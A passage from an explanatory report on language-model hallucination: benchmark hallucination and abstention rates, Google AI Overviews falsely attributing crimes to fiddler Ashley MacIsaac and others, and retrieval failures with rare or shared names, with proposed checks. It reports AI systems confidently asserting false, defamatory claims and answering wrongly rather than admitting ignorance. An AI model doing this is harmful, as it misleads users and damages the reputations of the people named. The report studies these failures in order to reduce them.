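|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (late 2026) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Invented, very cautious | 5% | 4% | 91% | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 gives far fewer wrong answers than the older models, yet its hallucination rate is only a little below Grok 4's. The rate counts only the questions a model doesn't get right. Claude Fable 5.2 has few of these, but it still answers more than half of them wrongly instead of admitting it doesn't know. The invented model has a very low hallucination rate but is almost useless, and some real models show the same pattern. The third-lowest rate on the current page, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters,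 first with 1%.

The Gemini models' 4% should therefore be reported with their accuracy, because a model can rarely invent answers and still get few questions right. At that rate, a model that got 70% of questions right would answer 1.2% wrongly, and one that got only 10% right would answer 3.6% wrongly.

PhantomBench and SimpleQA's error rate both use all questions as the denominator. For PhantomBench's invented terms, this gives the same result as dividing by the questions the model didn't get right, since no answer can be right. Dividing by the questions a model attempted comes closest to what a user sees. For GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, wrong answers make up 21% of all questions, 25% of the questions it didn't get right, and 57% of those it attempted.

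Models have improved rapidly over the past year on any of these measures. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, from late 2025, reported that only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and the best scored 13. By April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a top accuracy of 57%, for GPT-5.5, and a lowest hallucination rate of 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise to 79% and 67 understates the improvement. Models score almost the same on the public and private questions, so there is little sign that developers trained on the public ones.

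AI companies also publish results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a net score that subtracts one point for each wrong answer. According to OpenAI, its 2025 card for GPT-5 lists a small version of the model as abstaining on 52% of SimpleQA questions, with 22% right and 26% wrong, while o4-mini abstained on 1%, with 24% right and 75% wrong. When Kalai and colleagues later ran GPT-5-mini, it abstained on 63%. The pattern is the same, but the 11-point gap suggests that settings or the exact version matter, and that small differences between companies' published rates mean little.

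## Ashley MacIsaac: what search fixes and what it does not

The scores above measure what models can answer from memory. Many chatbots and search engines also fetch documents before they answer, a method called retrieval. This should help most with people and things a model has learned little about. But it can also supply true facts about the wrong person, as apparently happened with Ashley MacIsaac, a well-known Canadian fiddler.

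MacIsaac was due to play at the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia on 19 December 2025. Its leaders cancelled the concert after reading an AI Overview, the summary that Google's AI writes above its search results. According to The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025), MacIsaac told reporters that the summary listed convictions for sexual assault and internet luring and said he was on the national sex offender registry. None of it was true. The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025) reports that the summary had blended his biography with that of another man, apparently from Newfoundland and Labrador, who shares only his last name.

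The First Nation invited MacIsaac to play at a later date and apologised, blaming "an AI-assisted search" (Godin, *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation*). MacIsaac said he was frightened when he next went on stage and worried that other promoters might have quietly decided not to book him.

Google amended its results, but the error soon came back. The Globe and Mail found that searching for MacIsaac's name alone no longer produced an AI biography, but adding a town connected with the other man still produced a summary containing the false claim of a conviction. That summary later disappeared too. The town's name would have brought up articles about the other man, so the claim probably came from documents the search fetched, not from anything the model had learned about MacIsaac.

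In February 2026 MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario for 1.5 million Canadian dollars. In his statement of claim, quoted in Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google*, he blamed the AI Overview's "defective design" and complained that Google had never apologised. But he had told The Canadian Press the previous December that Google had apologised. *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Ridder, 2026) reports that he ended the lawsuit on 29 July without giving a reason, so no court tested his claims.

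This report's hypothesis doesn't explain the error about MacIsaac well, because plenty has been written about him and sexual offences are not typical of fiddlers. The convictions attributed to him seem to have been another person's, unlike the murders attributed to Arve Hjalmar Holmen, which were invented.

### Claims that the sources do not support

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. Some said Google searches had led them to believe the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. The government had never sued Wolf River, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, though, so Google's AI Overview may have attributed to Wolf River something true of others in its industry,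 which would fit the hypothesis better than MacIsaac's case does.

Wolf River sued Google in March 2025, alleging that the summary cited many sources, none of which contained the claim, and that one customer gave up a $150,000 contract because of the summary. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the suit as considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because Wolf River is apparently not a public figure and seems to have evidence of lost business. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110–210 million. In January 2026 a federal judge returned the case to Minnesota state court because Google had asked too late to move it to federal court. The case was still pending in mid-November, with no reported ruling on whether the summary was defamatory, according to 報新聞's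 *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese overview of such disputes.

A summary can also confuse two people who appear in the same story. James Keene, imprisoned for drug offences, was released early for helping the FBI by befriending Larry Hall, a convicted kidnapper serving a life sentence. The television series "Black Bird" dramatises the story. Keene alleges that Google's AI Overviews said he was serving a life sentence, "according to Wikipedia", although the Wikipedia article did not say so. The summaries may have given him Hall's sentence, much as ChatGPT described the whistleblower Brian Hood as one of the culprits. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene also accuses Google of publishing false claims until at least late September 2026, long after he had complained. A judge has let part of the case proceed, but Keene has not yet proved his allegations.

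### From a question to an answer

Suppose a user asks a model with web search where Bohdan Vrzalík, the invented Czech, was born. The model first turns the question into a query, such as "Bohdan Vrzalík birthplace". A program called a ranker then scores the documents in an index, which are often split into short passages, and returns the few that score highest. Software adds these results to the prompt, and the model reads them together with the question.

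The passages change the model's probabilities for the answer. If one of them says that Vrzalík was born in the small town of Tábor, the probability of Tábor might rise from 0.009 to more than 0.9. Retrieval adds evidence about the individual, which no decoding setting can do.

For a rare name, each of these steps can fail. There may be no document to find, as with the made-up terms that Jung and Gonen use to test models, or the ranker may miss one that exists. The model may mistake a document about somebody else for one about Vrzalík. It may also ignore what a passage says or read too much into it. If a passage says only that Vrzalík studied in Brno, the model may answer that he was born there.

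These risks add up. Suppose that a useful document exists for 60% of little-known people, that the ranker finds it 80% of the time, that the model connects it with the right person 80% of the time, and that it reads the document correctly 95% of the time. All four steps then succeed in

0.60 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 36%

of cases. (The numbers are invented.) In the other 64%, the model has to notice that something is wrong or fall back on a guess.

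### How much the documents help

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) measured the benefit of retrieval with PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on subjects ranging from famous to obscure. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters was right 16% of the time and a much larger version of GPT-3 was right 19% of the time, so greater size hardly helped. Retrieval helped a great deal on these questions, and small models with retrieval could beat much larger ones without it.

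Retrieval sometimes made GPT-3's answers about popular subjects worse. It raised accuracy across the whole test from about 34% to 41%, but on about 10% of the questions, GPT-3 was right from memory and wrong after reading a Wikipedia passage. Unhelpful passages caused most of these errors. The top passage contained the answer to only 14% of these questions, compared with 42% overall.

Newer systems gain far more from search. In *New tools for building agents* (2025), OpenAI reported that GPT-4o answered about 38% of SimpleQA's questions correctly without search, while a version with web search answered 90%. DeepSeek reported a similar rise for its R1-0528 model the same year, from about 28% to 92%. These models could search the whole web, whereas GPT-3 in the PopQA experiment received a passage from Wikipedia.

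But SimpleQA is a favourable test for search. It includes a question only if two people independently found the same answer online, so a suitable document nearly always exists. A search could also turn up the answer key, because the questions and answers are public. The results show that search can supply most obscure facts that somebody has published. They show much less about how well it works for a private person like Holmen, on whom there may be nothing to find.

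Many obscure subjects have little written about them. Braslavski and colleagues counted 426,449 rivers in the database Wikidata. Only 40,914 of them had an English Wikipedia article, and more than half of those articles were stubs, which Wikipedia's editors considered too short and incomplete.

### Rankers and unfamiliar names

Traditional rankers look for the words of the query in each document and give rare words more weight. In a simple version, the weight of a word is

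weight = ln(documents in the index / documents containing the word)

If "Vrzalík" appears in 2 of 10 million documents, its weight is ln(5,000,000), or about 15.4. If "born" appears in 2 million of them, its weight is only 1.6. An unusual name therefore affects the search results much more than a common word does, which is what the user needs.

Many newer rankers compare meanings instead. A neural network turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers, *q* and *d*, and the ranker scores their similarity:

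score = *q*₁*d*₁ + *q*₂*d*₂ + *q*₃*d*₃ + …

Such a "dense" ranker can match "birthplace" with "native town", even though they share no words. But it has to represent Vrzalík's name using a network whose training data may not have included it. That representation may be close to that of any other Czech surname, so the ranker may return biographies of other Czechs. The ranker then has the same problem with rare names that retrieval was supposed to solve.

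Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*. Their EntityQuestions test consists of plain questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?", about a Norwegian musician. On average, a keyword ranker placed a passage with the answer among its top 20 results for 71.2% of the questions, while a widely used dense ranker did so for 49.7%. For questions about birthplaces, the gap was about 50 percentage points. The dense ranker handled uncommon names only if it had been trained on questions of the same form.

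These rankers are old, and many current systems combine both methods. The comparison still shows that a model can miss a document that a plain keyword search would have found. So a false answer after a search doesn't prove that the web lacks the right answer.

### Two people with one name

Keyword matching is of little use when two people share a name, as with Abe Lincoln the US president and Abe Lincoln the jazz trombonist. Chen, Gudapati and colleagues (2021) tested document rankers on pairs like this in *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*. The rankers were about twice as likely to return the wrong documents when the question was about the less popular person.

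Obscure subjects are also more likely to share a name. Braslavski and colleagues found 3,293 non-unique names among Wikipedia's rivers, and warn that such names cause particular trouble when software gathers evidence by searching.

MacIsaac was almost certainly the better known of the two men, so a preference for famous people should have protected him. Rankers divide documents into passages, which may help explain why it didn't. A newspaper usually gives a defendant's full name once and then uses only the surname, so a passage from the article may describe "MacIsaac's" convictions without a first name. Next to several passages about the fiddler, it would look like part of his biography. Nobody outside Google can check whether this happened.

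In *AmbigDocs* (2024), Lee, Ye and Choi tested how models answer questions when given documents about several people or things that share a name. A good answer to "Where was Michael Jordan educated?" would cover the basketball player and the computer scientist separately. The models often merged facts about different people or gave an answer without saying which person it was about.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) made the task harder in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*. Their RAMDocs test mixes documents about different subjects of the same name with misinformation and irrelevant text. A model has to give every valid answer and leave out the false ones. The best result they report for existing methods, with Llama 3.3 70B, is 32.6%. That figure combines several difficulties, so it doesn't measure how often models confuse one person with another. In ordinary searches,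 most documents are probably about the person the user meant.

They also tried a remedy in which a separate copy of the model reads each document and proposes an answer. The copies then debate, and another model combines the results. This improved scores on AmbigDocs by up to 11.4 percentage points over strong existing methods. It would be a sensible safeguard for a case like MacIsaac's, because each copy has to identify whom its own document is about before the answers are combined. But a copy may be unable to do this if its passage gives only a surname.

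### When the documents fall short

Once a passage is in the prompt, models tend to adopt its claims. For *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou gave six models, including GPT-4o, documents with altered facts. When a model had answered correctly without the document, it still adopted the document's false answer more than 60% of the time. This happened more often when the model was less confident in its original answer and when the false one was more plausible. Obscure subjects tend to meet both conditions, since a model is rarely confident about a little-known man's birthplace and almost any town would be plausible.

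A document can also mislead a model without containing any errors. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sufficient Context*, call a set of documents sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definite answer. A passage that mentions only where Vrzalík studied would not be sufficient to answer where he was born. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro sort questions by whether the documents supplied with them were sufficient, and its labels matched human experts' labels 93% of the time.

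Large models such as GPT-4o did well with sufficient documents but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when the documents were insufficient. The effect was most striking in Gemma, a smaller model, which answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no documents but 66.1% with insufficient ones. Relevant-looking text seems to make a model more likely to answer, even when the text doesn't contain the answer. Andrej Karpathy's familiar name seems to have had a similar effect on Claude.

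Chatbots with web search can make confident errors even on a task that ordinary search handles well. In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025) gave eight such chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and URL. They chose excerpts for which a standard Google search returned the original article in its first three results. The chatbots still got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its answers. Some publishers block chatbots from their pages, which could explain why a chatbot didn't find an article, but not why it named a different one.

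### Whether search helps with groups

Search can supply facts about a little-documented culture. A chatbot that doesn't know where the pastry kyvyrma comes from needs only one good page about Gagauz cooking to find out. But no such page can tell it what a Gagauz neighbour is like, and a search for that is likely to find generalisations.

In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) compared models working from memory with the same models using either web search or a purpose-built collection of cultural facts. Web search significantly improved scores on multiple-choice questions about customs, objects and institutions, but it also made the models more likely to give stereotyped judgements.

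One plausible reason is that a search for whether people of some nationality are stingy will mostly find pages that mention the stereotype, including jokes and criticism. A model that counts every mention as evidence will then treat the stereotype as confirmed, and pretraining has the same weakness.

The purpose-built collection helped less than web search, partly because it lacked many of the necessary facts and partly because the ranker often failed to find the ones it had. In a separate test, people judged how familiar with the culture the models' longer answers seemed, and search did not improve the ratings.

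### Searching less, checking more, or declining

Since retrieval can make correct answers wrong, a system could search only when it needs to. Mallen and colleagues tried this by using retrieval only for subjects below a popularity threshold, set separately for each type of question. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 41.2% with constant retrieval to 46.5%. A system that always chose correctly between memory and retrieval would have reached about 51%, so this simple rule achieved roughly half of the possible gain.

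The same rule might have protected MacIsaac, because a model that knew him well would have written his biography from memory. But a model's memory goes out of date, and a famous person can be in this morning's news. A system could instead search whenever the model is unsure, for example when two of its answers disagree or its activations suggest an unfamiliar name. Like other checks based on uncertainty, this would catch invented birthdays better than strong stereotypes.

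Another option is to check an answer after the model has written it. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe one such system, SAFE, in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. SAFE uses a language model to split a long answer into individual claims and rewrite each to make sense by itself, for example by replacing "he" with a name. The model then runs several Google searches for each claim and decides whether the results support it. On about 16,000 claims, SAFE agreed with human raters 72% of the time. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE to be right in 76. They designed SAFE to evaluate models, but a company could use the same steps to remove unsupported claims before users see them.

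This check can fail when people share a name. A checker searching for evidence that "MacIsaac was convicted of sexual assault" would find a genuine article about a different MacIsaac and approve the claim. It needs to compare details such as first name, age, home town and profession to confirm that the article is about the same person. If the details don't match, or the article doesn't give them, it is safer to leave the claim out, because omitting a true conviction does far less harm than adding a false one.

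A narrower check tests only whether the page cited for a sentence supports it. If Wolf River's account is correct, this would have stopped the claim about the attorney general, because none of the cited pages contained it. Citations that didn't support their sentences were common in early AI search engines. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences that four such systems produced, and that about a quarter of the citations did not support their sentences.

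A system can also decline whenever the documents are insufficient, but this costs some correct answers. Suppose that a model answers 100 questions. The documents are sufficient for 60 of them, and it gets 57 of these right. They are insufficient for the other 40, but it still gets 16 right from memory or by guessing:

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 73 | 27 | 0 |
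| Decline if the documents are insufficient | 57 | 3 | 40 |

In this example, whose numbers are also invented, declining to answer removes nearly all the errors but also 16 correct answers. Joren and colleagues tried to keep more of the correct answers by combining the judgement of sufficiency with the model's own confidence. This raised the share of correct answers by a modest 2–10% among the questions that the models answered.

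Testing whether the articles contain enough information to answer the question would not have helped MacIsaac, because the test assumes that they are about the right person. Articles about the other man's convictions would pass, since they contain everything needed for a definite answer.
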